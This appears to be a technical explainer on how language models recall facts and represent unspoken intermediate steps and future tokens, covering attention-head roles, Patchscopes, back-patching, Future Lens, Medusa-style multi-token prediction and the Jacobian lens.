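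- Subject heads draw mainly on the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not the question asks for them.
- Relation heads draw mainly on the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of sports or countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads draw on both and often favour the correct answer.
- MLPs at the last position promote many answers of the right kind, much as relation heads do.

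Subject heads can promote an attribute of the subject that the prompt doesn't request. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes basketball. One head in layer 22 promotes basketball for basketball players but has no such effect for other sports.

A toy example shows how the model can still get the answer right. The scores are invented.

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Probability |
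|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.79 |
| basketball | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.11 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.11 |

The subject evidence supports USA and basketball equally, and the relation evidence supports USA and France equally. Only USA gets support from both, so its score is twice the next highest, and the softmax makes it seven times as probable.

Real outputs show the same kinds of near miss. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium is the wrong country, and Paris is the city where the tower stands.

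Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score. Each component's importance also varied by relation. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the loss (prediction error) by 17% for questions about an athlete's sport but by 170% for questions about the league. Removing the MLPs' contribution raised it by 483% and 105%, respectively.

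In both accounts, the subject's state is enriched and attention heads draw attributes from it, but the accounts differ on the role of the query. If the relation directed the search, heads should attend more strongly to the subject when the question asks for the kind of attribute they supply. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples.

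The additive account can also explain some of the original results. An attention sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a subject head and a relation head in the same layer could produce an extraction event together, even if neither ranked the answer first on its own. Blocking either source of evidence would then make such events rarer, as Geva and colleagues observed. An event count also misses any component that raises the answer's score without making it the top token, so the rates of 68.2% and 31.3% are a poor measure of how much each kind of sublayer contributes.

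The division into four categories is approximate. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if, on average, more than ten times as much of its contribution comes from the subject as from the relation, a boundary they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Their prompts also favour common, clear-cut answers such as sports and countries. In brief checks they found the same types of head in GPT-2 and GPT-J, so different models alone don't explain their disagreement with Geva and colleagues.

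This may depend on model size, however. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation's tokens. When the team blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head went back to promoting the same set of sports for every player, so the relation's tokens had evidently picked up information about the athlete first. A knockout at the last position can miss this indirect route.

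Extraction also sometimes begins before enrichment has finished. In about half of the main paths that Hochman and colleagues traced in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 64% of those in Qwen3 8B, at least one layer had to both transform the entity's own state and pass information about the entity to later positions. In roughly 15% of all paths, this transfer had to begin in the first layer, when the specific attribute should not yet be available.

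### The unspoken middle step

Some questions require two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity. His name appears in neither the question nor the answer, so if the hidden states contain any trace of it, the model computed it without writing it.

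Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for such traces in six LLaMA and Pythia models, using 82,020 questions. For each model, they first removed the questions it could answer by a shortcut. For example, they removed a question if the model still produced Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

Patchscopes decodes a state by patching it into a different prompt and having the model describe what the state encodes. This prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and ends with a placeholder, x. The experimenter replaces the state at x with the one under study. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the state encoded him. The method can recover names that span several tokens, and it found bridge entities in early layers where vocabulary projection didn't rank them near the top.

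At the last token of "Imagine", the bridge entity was decodable in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. It usually appeared in early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt, in 71% to 86% of correctly answered cases. Based on the averages for correct answers, John Lennon would first appear around layer 9 and Yoko Ono around layer 14 in LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

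Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing between the two positions by blocking attention over seven layers at a time, projecting the sublayer outputs, and applying Patchscopes to the last token. At least one of these three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers. This criterion is generous, but together with the order of the layers, the result supports a sequential process.

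The final step also differed from single-fact recall in GPT-2. In all six models, the answer was the top token in MLP outputs more often than in attention outputs.

Decoding John Lennon at "Imagine" does not by itself prove that the model took the first step in order to answer the question, because ordinary enrichment could put Lennon there as someone prominently associated with the song. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity was decodable in 46% of cases both when the model answered correctly and when it did not.

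### Why the second step can fail

A model may correctly answer that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, yet fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Biran and colleagues collected failures of this kind.

Their explanation depends on the fixed order of the layers. Suppose the layers that hold facts about Lennon's marriage are mostly in the first half of the network. When a prompt names Lennon directly, the state at his name passes through all of them. In the two-step question, the model first has to derive his identity from the state at "Imagine". If that happens late, the layers that hold the marriage facts have already run, and the model can't go back to them.

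The team tested this with back-patching. They saved a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so the layers in between processed it again. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first decodable, correct answers | Bridge entity first decodable, failures | Failures that some back-patch at the last token corrected |
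|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

Back-patching shows that a second pass through some layers can often supply what was missing. It is weaker evidence of how many failures have this cause, because the team counted back-patching as successful if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes may be due to chance. The timing data are also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared clearly later in failures for three of the six models but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

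Late resolution isn't the only possible cause. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes work from 2025 by Yu and colleagues on questions of the form "Imagine's performer's spouse is". Errors often occurred when upper-layer features at "performer" favoured the bridge entity (here John Lennon) so strongly that it outscored the answer. This resembles the near misses with basketball in the additive account. Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets lower layers use information from higher layers at other positions. It substantially improved accuracy, which also fits the late-resolution explanation.

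### Longer chains

If a model works through a question one fact at a time, each bridge entity should become decodable before the entities that depend on it. Some more recent work shows this pattern for two steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied vocabulary projection to a trained model and found strong evidence for the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5. The paper calls layer 5 a transition layer between the two steps.

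Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four steps. With more than two steps, the final answer could become decodable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. They found no such reversal for two-step questions. For four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject around layer 5.6.

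If the model worked in strict sequence, the answer couldn't appear before the facts it depends on. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers use the accumulated context to recall many loosely related candidates at once, and that attention in deeper layers extracts the relevant one. The early answer would then be more of a guess than a conclusion. Relation heads illustrate how this could happen, since the last words of a question can favour a set of likely answers before the model has worked out the rest.

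Liu and colleagues warn, however, that when Patchscopes decodes shallow states, it can generate names that match an entity by chance. They therefore repeated the analysis with filters, and the reversal between the final answer and the first bridge entity remained for Llama 3 on four-step questions.

To test whether the early signal affected the output, they ran the model with noise added to the subject's embedding, then patched individual states from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J, disrupting shallow states at the last few tokens damaged the output more than disrupting those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, the subject mattered much more. A weaker model may therefore rely more on the early signal, and a stronger one more on facts retrieved at the subject.

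In their data, models often answered multi-step questions incorrectly even when they could recall every fact separately. On such questions, Llama 3 was correct 59% of the time with two steps and 41% with either three or four. GPT-J's rates were 44%, 27% and 19%. When the models failed, later entities were harder to decode from shallow layers, and the final answer often did not stand out at the last token, even in deep layers. This suggests that both recall and extraction can fail.

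### Shortcuts and newer models

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without reasoning in two steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year, because the actor and the country often occur together in training text, or because the United States is a common answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together during training.

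Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. No earlier text could have linked the made-up fact to the answer, so the successes are strong evidence that the models combined the two facts. The failures show that a model can learn two facts without being able to connect them internally.

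Newer models do better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tested models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The answer is radon, and reaching it requires the intermediate number 86. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. However, Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model represented 86 before it answered, but researchers have also used the Jacobian lens to look for such unspoken steps.

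## Predicting several tokens ahead from one hidden state

Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J produces "New" from the final state at "in", then "York" and "City" from the states at later positions. Pal and colleagues asked whether a decoder could recover "York" and "City" from a single state at "in". They use N for the distance from the next token, so "New" is at N=0, "York" at N=1 and "City" at N=2.

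### Four decoders

Each of their four methods starts from one hidden state, h(ℓ, T), at layer ℓ and the last position T. The goal is to match GPT-J's own prediction N tokens later. The most direct method is a linear map, g, from the state to vocabulary scores:

scores(T+N) ≈ g(h(ℓ, T))

GPT-J's output has 50,400 entries, so each of these maps has about 206 million weights. A smaller linear map, f, predicts the final-layer state that GPT-J will have N positions later:

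h(L, T+N) ≈ f(h(ℓ, T))

Here L is the last layer. GPT-J's own unembedding then turns the predicted state into token scores, so f needs only about 17 million weights. Unlike the tuned lens, which stays at one position, f predicts the state at a later position.

In the toy model with the words New, York and Paris, the state (2, 1) made New the top word. If f swaps the two numbers, the resulting state (1, 2) makes York the top word, as in the steering example, with a score of 2 and a probability of about 0.71.

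The toy map also shows that a decoder can predict a future word that the hidden state doesn't encode. York's score of 2 comes from the number that originally stood for New. If the state had been (2, 0), with no trace of York, the same map would have returned (0, 2) and given York a probability of 0.79. The map would only have captured that York often follows New, as a bigram model does.

The remaining methods use GPT-J itself as the decoder. They use patching to transplant the state into a run on an unrelated prompt, c, at the last of its M tokens:

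prediction = G(c ‖ h(ℓ, M) := h(ℓ, T))

G is the whole model, and the part after the bars describes the replacement. Pal and colleagues tried four fixed prompts, including "The multi-tokens present here are". None mentions New York, so if GPT-J now outputs "New", the information must have come from the transplanted state.

A fixed prompt may fail to bring out information that the state contains. The last method therefore replaces it with a soft prompt, a series of ten trained vectors that take the place of word embeddings and need not correspond to real words. Pal and colleagues trained one soft prompt per layer, leaving GPT-J unchanged, to minimize:

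KL(p̂(M+N); p(T+N))

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here p is GPT-J's prediction in the original run, and p̂ is its prediction after the transplant. A soft prompt has 40,960 trained numbers, far fewer than either linear map, but this decoder also uses every GPT-J layer above the transplant. Prompts trained for N=1 gave the best results and also worked well at other distances.

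### Results in GPT-J

The team trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset, and the soft prompts on 10,000 of them. They tested all four methods on another 1,000 positions, with an average of 535 tokens of preceding text. A method was correct if its top token matched GPT-J's. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in percent.

| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
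|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary scores | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a final-layer state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant into a soft prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

At N=1, the soft prompt was more than twice as accurate as the bigram baseline (20.1%). Both linear maps also beat the baseline, but the fixed prompt only barely beat it.

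These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work on arbitrary text. The team used only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, and text around such positions is likely more predictable than average. GPT-J may also have memorized some of the passages during training.

Accuracy rose sharply with GPT-J's confidence. For the soft prompt at N=1, it was 26% when confidence was below 30%, 57% between 30% and 60%, 77% between 60% and 90%, and 95% above 90%. High-confidence readings are therefore much more reliable than low-confidence ones. But text that is easy to continue would produce the same pattern even if the state contained little specific information about later words.

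Future tokens can evidently be read from a hidden state even when they are not part of a multi-token name such as New York, which the model may treat as one unit. Accuracy on named entities was 44%, 42% and 37% for N=1, 2 and 3, slightly lower than on the full test set.

The type of the last token in the context made more difference. At layer 14, the soft prompt reached 52% at N=1 when that token was a lowercase word or a word with a space before it, compared with 21% for the linear map to a final-layer state. After uppercase tokens with no space before them, the soft prompt reached only 23%, less than either linear map, but that score is unreliable because the group had only about 24 test tokens.

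### The transplants receive the intermediate tokens

The rows of the table do not measure the same thing. To predict City at N=2, a linear map receives only the state at "in". In the transplant methods, the experimenter also adds the intermediate tokens from GPT-J's original run:

prediction = G(c + [New, York] ‖ h(ℓ, M) := h(ℓ, T))

GPT-J would often continue "New York" with "City" even without a transplant. The transplant scores therefore measure how well the model predicts a later token given the state and all the tokens in between, while the linear maps predict that token from the state alone, whatever sequence of tokens might come in between.

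Suppose GPT-J gives "New" a 72% chance of coming next, "York" a 95% chance of following "New", and "York" no chance of following any other token. A perfect decoder that reads only the hidden state can give "York" a probability of only 0.72 × 0.95, or about 68%. A decoder that reads the same state and also receives the token "New" can give "York" 95%.

This difference explains why the linear maps become less accurate with distance while the fixed prompt improves from 20.8% to 36.5%. The linear maps' decline would be expected if the state contains less about more distant tokens. The state can hardly contain more about the fourth upcoming token than about the second, but by N=3 GPT-J has received three real tokens of the continuation and can use them to predict the next one.

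The surprisal scores support the same conclusion. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-J, in its original run, assigned to the decoder's top token, so a lower score means a more plausible guess. At N=1, the fixed prompt was less accurate than the linear map to a final-layer state (20.8% vs. 29.2%), but its best surprisal was much lower (8.8 vs. 14.1). This is probably because a model that has received "New" will usually choose a word that can follow it, even when that word isn't the right one.

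So the soft prompt's lead over the linear maps does not prove that it extracts more from the state. The linear maps may also have had too little data, with 100,000 training positions for millions of weights. Their scores better indicate what a simple decoder can find in the state alone.

### What the trained prompt may supply

The fixed and soft prompts receive the same intermediate tokens, so these tokens alone cannot explain the accuracy gap of almost 28 percentage points between them at N=1. The soft prompt could raise accuracy either by helping GPT-J use the transplanted state or by making GPT-J better at continuing ordinary text. The fixed prompts are a poor baseline for ordinary text because several end with an opening quotation mark or bracket, which makes an unusual continuation more likely.

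A soft prompt of ten vectors can encode general features of the Pile, such as common words and typical formatting, though not the answers to 1,000 unseen test cases. GPT-J can combine these features with the intermediate tokens. The bigram model only partly controls for this, because it has none of GPT-J's knowledge of language.

Accuracy at the last layer provides a better check. A transplanted state can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. GPT-J has no attention after layer 28, its last, so a state transplanted there cannot affect any prediction at N=1 or beyond. Accuracy at that layer therefore reflects only the soft prompt and the intermediate tokens. Pal and colleagues found that accuracy was highest in the middle layers, around layer 14. The difference between that peak and the last-layer score is a better estimate of the state's contribution than the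 full 48.4%.

Part of the decline after the middle layers comes from the method itself, because a state transplanted higher up passes through fewer layers in which later positions can use it. The decline therefore does not prove that the model discards information about later tokens there. In the early layers, the state has passed through few layers in which it could collect information from the rest of the text.

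### Marty McFly

Pal and colleagues used the soft prompts to build a display that shows, for every layer and position, the four upcoming tokens predicted from the hidden state there. Their example is "Marty McFly from", which names the hero of the film *Back to the Future*. At the word "from", the predictions from early layers are places, such as Australia or Boston. Around layer 6, they begin to refer to a film, and by layer 25 they are "Back to the Future" with high confidence.

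The sequence fits the general account of factual recall. Many phrases of the form "someone from" continue with a place, so the early guesses need little information about Marty McFly, while the later ones depend on who he is. The display also shows "Marty" continued with the surname Donough. This is a guess from the first name, because states at that point have no access to "McFly".

Some of the four tokens are stronger evidence than others. Once a run has produced "Back to the", GPT-J can add "Future" with little information from the state, so the state may have contributed little more than the identity of the film. The example also doesn't show whether GPT-J uses the later words when it writes the first one. Researchers have since used Future Lens to study that question through the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word.

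### Patchscopes and the general transplant

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned the transplant into a general framework, which other researchers later used to look for unspoken bridge entities such as John Lennon. The experimenter chooses a target prompt, a position in it, a target model, a target layer and a function f that may transform the state on the way:

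h*(ℓ*, i*) := f(h(ℓ, i))

The stars mark the target run. Future Lens transplants a hidden state into the same layer of the same model, with a different prompt and no transformation. Vocabulary projection is also a special case, where the target is the last layer and the prompt no longer matters. The tuned lens adds a trained linear correction as f.

The choice of prompt determines what the experimenter can find out. To recover the next token, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt listing arbitrary tokens, each written twice with an arrow between the copies, so that the model would output the token encoded in the hidden state they inserted at the end. This method required no training, and from layer 10 upwards it matched the final prediction more often than either vocabulary projection or a linear correction in four models, including GPT-J.

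With a prompt that asks for a description, the same method can show how a model resolves a name across layers. In Vicuna 13B, the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" produced a description of a country when taken from layers 1 to 3, of a royal title from layers 4 and 5, and of Diana herself from layer 6.

Prompts can also be written to elicit a particular fact. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues transplanted the state at a company's name in GPT-J, the model named the chief executive 48% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 5% for a linear probe. The linear relation maps had also failed on this relation. The comparison with the probe favours the transplant, though, because a transplant counted as correct if any target layer produced the name within 20 tokens, and many of the probes had few training examples.

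Ghandeharioun and colleagues also warn that the layers above the transplant can add information. If a state identifies the company, those layers may retrieve its chief executive's name, even if the state did not yet contain it. The same could be true of future tokens. A state might represent New York as a single place, and the layers above could produce "New" followed by "York" from it. The transplant shows that the model can get from the state to the words, but not how much of the information about those words was already in the state.

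However, the replacement affects only one layer and those above it. In lower layers, later tokens can still use the original state at that position. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that this may explain why descriptions of entities became less accurate when the transplanted states came from later layers. In Future Lens, too, some of the soft prompt's influence can reach later tokens without passing through the transplanted state.

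### Prediction heads on a finished model

Predicting several tokens from one state can speed up text generation. A language model normally needs a full pass through its layers for every token it writes. Much of the time for each pass is spent moving the model's weights from memory, so checking several tokens together takes little longer than producing one. In speculative decoding, a fast component drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. The speed of such a system is a rough measure of how well the drafting component predicts future tokens.

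Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, used this approach in a way that closely resembles the Future Lens linear maps. They attached extra prediction heads (small networks, unrelated to attention heads) to the final hidden state of a finished model. Head k predicts the token at N=k:

p(k) = softmax(W₂ · [SiLU(W₁ · h) + h])

SiLU is a simple non-linear function. Before training, W₁ is zero and W₂ is a copy of the model's output matrix, so every head initially predicts the next token. Training then adapts each head to predict the token at its own distance ahead, while the model stays unchanged.

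On Vicuna-7B, the heads made text generation about 1.5 times as fast on their own and 2.18 times as fast with tree attention, which lets the model check many combinations of the heads' top predictions at once. For example, two options for one token and three for the next give six continuations to check. The improvement suggests that the right token is often among a head's top predictions but not ranked first. Cai and colleagues found that no more than five heads were needed, so predictions further ahead added little.

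Acceptance rates measure the quality of the drafts more directly. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct accepted an average of 57% of the tokens drafted by its Medusa heads, ranging from 50% to 66% across six tasks. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that such rates limit how far ahead it is useful to draft, because the model can accept a token only if it has accepted every drafted token before it. If each token has a 60% chance of being accepted when the earlier ones have been, the first three are all accepted only about 22% of the time.

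Speculative decoding methods differ in much the same way as linear maps and transplants. *EntMTP* (2026) describes each Medusa head as predicting its token without access to the other drafted tokens. Hydra, a later design, gives each head the tokens that earlier heads have drafted. Those drafts can be wrong, whereas the Future Lens transplants always receive the tokens that GPT-J produced.

### What the final layers leave out

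A Medusa speedup depends on the hardware and the drafting scheme as well as on the hidden state. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, measured prediction accuracy instead, and compared it with the best forecast they could extract from the model's ordinary predictions. For the second coming token, this forecast adds up the probabilities over every likely next token y:

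p(second token) = Σ p(second token | text, y) · p(y | text)

This calculation gave York 68% in the example above. It requires a separate prediction for each y, so it is too slow for everyday use, but it is a fair standard for judging a decoder that does not receive the next token.

They trained prediction heads on four frozen Pythia models using German-to-English translation, where the source sentence makes later words fairly predictable. The heads placed the correct second token among their top five guesses 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 68% to 78% for the slow calculation. Each head was a full transformer layer that could use the states at all earlier positions, so it had more information than a Medusa head or a Future Lens map.

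Mehra and colleagues attribute the gap to specialization. Especially in large models, intermediate states begin to resemble the final next-token prediction well before the last layer, and may by then have lost information useful for later tokens. When they trained the model and heads together, letting the heads combine states from several layers improved accuracy in three of the four models, which fits this explanation. The middle-layer peak in Future Lens also fits, although it is partly due to the transplant method.

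The gap could exist even if the state contains the needed information. The slow calculation runs the model again for every possible next token, which is more work than a small head can do. The state may also contain information in a form that the head did not learn to use. The result still shows that a model, given enough computation, can predict two tokens ahead better than a simple head can from the model's late states.

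### Drafting with access to the whole text

Some newer methods use more than one hidden state. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, appended placeholder tokens to a prompt and examined the model's predictions at those positions. For their example prompt, "what is two plus two?", an unmodified model ranked the correct future tokens in its top 200 predictions. Fine-tuning with mask tokens moved them into the top ten.

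The Apple team then trained Tulu3-8B to fill in up to eight masks at once. They added small weight adjustments that apply only at the mask positions, so the model's ordinary predictions stayed the same. A separate small network made the drafted tokens consistent with one another. The table shows the average number of tokens the system produced per pass. Ordinary generation produces one, and the maximum with eight masks is nine.

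| Test | 1 mask | 2 masks | 4 masks | 8 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 1.86 | 2.63 | 3.87 | 5.35 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.84 | 2.58 | 3.75 | 5.22 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 1.48 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Average of 13 tests | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.69 | 3.17 |

The gain from each extra mask roughly estimates how often all the drafts up to that point are correct. Going from seven masks to eight raised the average for code from 5.14 to 5.35, so about one pass in five produced eight correct drafts in a row. On PopQA, the eighth mask added almost nothing, so how far ahead a model can draft depends on the kind of text. Samragh and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics do better because their future tokens are more predictable.

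The model still generated text faster than usual when the team reduced the weight adjustments to rank 1, the smallest possible size. The team takes this as evidence that ordinary training had already given the model substantial knowledge about future tokens. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) drafts tokens with masks without adjusting the model's weights at all, and cites Future Lens as part of its rationale.

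But these experiments measure how far ahead the network can predict when it has extra positions to work in, rather than what a single state contains. The masks pass through every layer and can attend to all the preceding text, so the model may compute a future token at the mask's position instead of retrieving it from an earlier one.

### Training states to hold more

Models can also be trained from the start to predict several tokens ahead. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models with four output heads that predict the next four tokens from a shared set of layers. When a model with 7 billion parameters generated code, it accepted an average of 2.5 of the 3 tokens suggested by the extra heads. This made generation 3.0 times as fast for code, and 2.7 times as fast for ordinary text. The paper reports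 that heads trained this way are much more accurate than heads added to a finished model. Developers of frontier models have since adopted similar modules.

The higher accuracy shows what hidden states can hold when a model is trained to store it, so it is weak evidence about the states of GPT-J or other models trained only to predict the next token. The comparison does suggest that hidden states can hold more information about the future than ordinary training puts there.

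*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses by using that room. During training, a small extra network uses the final state at one position to predict the model's own intermediate states up to several positions later. The team discards this network after training, so its purpose is to change the model's states, not to speed up generation. They then trained linear probes on the final states of models with about 1.4 billion parameters and tested how well the probes could identify each of the next 20 tokens.

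Models trained to look ahead generally made later tokens easier to decode than ordinary training did, but often became worse at predicting the next one. Czinczoll and colleagues express this trade-off as an anticipation cost:

anticipation cost = increase in next-token error / gain in accuracy on later tokens

The LightMTP models were among those whose next-token predictions worsened least. One version matched ordinary training on held-out text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.683 per byte, while a version of the Gloeckle design scored 1.712. Adding a penalty that kept states at different positions from becoming too similar made later tokens even easier to decode, but raised the error on the next token.

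The benefits also depended on how far ahead the token was. A simpler version of the Gloeckle design, with linear heads, gave the best results for the second to fifth tokens ahead. From the twelfth token onwards, its states gave worse results than the ordinary model's.

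## Reading states by their effect on later words

Future Lens and the prediction heads that followed it learn from examples which tokens tend to come after a given state. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates how a small change to the state would change the model's output at the same position and at every later one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

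### From a derivative to a list of words

Suppose an experimenter slightly raises one number in h(ℓ, i), the state at layer ℓ and position i. The remaining layers carry the change into the final state at position i, and attention carries it to later positions. The Jacobian ∂h(L, j)/∂h(ℓ, i), a matrix of derivatives, measures the effect on the final state at position j. Here L is the last layer, and j is either i itself or a later position. The J-lens averages these matrices over many prompts and all such pairs of positions:

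J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, j) / ∂h(ℓ, i) over prompts, i and j ≥ i

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a state, the experimenter multiplies it by the matrix, then applies the model's final rescaling and the unembedding U:

scores(ℓ, i) = norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, i)) · U

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes norm(h(ℓ, i)) · U, the ordinary vocabulary projection.

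The toy state (2, 1, 5), whose third number doesn't affect the projection, shows what the average can add. Suppose the remaining layers leave the state unchanged at its own position, and that their only effect on the next position is to add the third number to the second. Averaging the two effects turns (2, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 2.5). Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are:

| Token | Vocabulary projection | J-lens |
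|---|---|---|
| New | 2 | 1 |
| York | 1 | 3 |
| Paris | −2 | −1 |

York now ranks first because the 5 helps to produce it one position later. But the state (2, 6, 0), in which York would come next, would get the same J-lens scores, because the average includes words that may come later but discards their timing.

Averaging also removes much of what is specific to one prompt. A single Jacobian mixes a state's general effect on later words with its effect in one particular text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although ten sequences were enough to outperform both vocabulary projection and the tuned lens. Linear relation decoding also averages Jacobians, but only for the step from a subject to one kind of answer.

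Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the state that raises that token's score. In one experiment, the team told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected, while adding the vector for "lightning" to the states on the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" only when its answer reached the point of naming the thought. It also reported the right word in most trials with other words. A J-lens vector can therefore influence a word much later in the text without forcing the model to write it immediately.

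### Why the tuned lens skips steps

The tuned lens also multiplies the state by one matrix per layer, but its matrix is trained to match the model's final prediction. In one of the team's prompts, the model had to identify the planet Mars to answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. Vocabulary projection also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

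The training target explains the difference. If a state contains Mars and the text requires a colour, a lens that outputs "red" gets a better training score than one that outputs "Mars". A derivative instead measures what happens when one part of the state changes and the rest of the text stays fixed. Strengthening Mars makes the word "Mars" more likely in many contexts, but makes "red" more likely mainly in contexts that concern colour, which are a small share of those in a broad average.

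In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over vocabulary projection came from its offset b, which is the same for every input. Its better predictions there therefore give us almost no information about the particular state being read.

The contrast between derivatives and trained predictors is less absolute than it may seem, however. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein to show that, under certain conditions:

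average Jacobian = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here y is the average final-layer state from the current position onwards, and Cov is the covariance. The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression of y on h. The equation holds if the states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and y depends only on h. In that case the J-lens would be a linear forecast of y.

Real models meet neither condition exactly. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about a related lens, which they roughly justify with the same theorem. The second condition matters more for unspoken steps. A regression can attribute to a state anything the surrounding text makes likely, whereas a derivative holds that text fixed.

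### Tests against the other lenses

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, covering two-step questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. Each prompt required a known intermediate word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team chose one position per prompt in advance and counted the word as found if it was among the top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k values.

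The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over vocabulary projection was modest for two-step questions and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens did worst, and found almost nothing in the rhyme and association sets. The next token at the chosen positions in those two sets was a line break or a full stop, so a lens that predicts the next token could reveal little.

The order reversed when the team scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than plain projection through most of the network. So a lens that predicts the next token well can still be poor at showing what else a state contains.

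J-lens vectors also had more influence on the model's output. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either of the other lenses.

### Where in the network the lens works

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth. The J-lens readout was mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, it strongly favoured a few words, and the top word often persisted over neighbouring positions, before the readout switched to the next token in the remaining layers. For example, when the model copied a sentence while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, the readout in the middle of the word "crookedly" showed "orange" and then, in the last few layers, the fragment that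 completed the word.

The early noise could mean that the first layers contain no such words or that the lens cannot read them. Yan and colleagues offer some support for the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the network as linear and the states as Gaussian were larger in layers further from the output.

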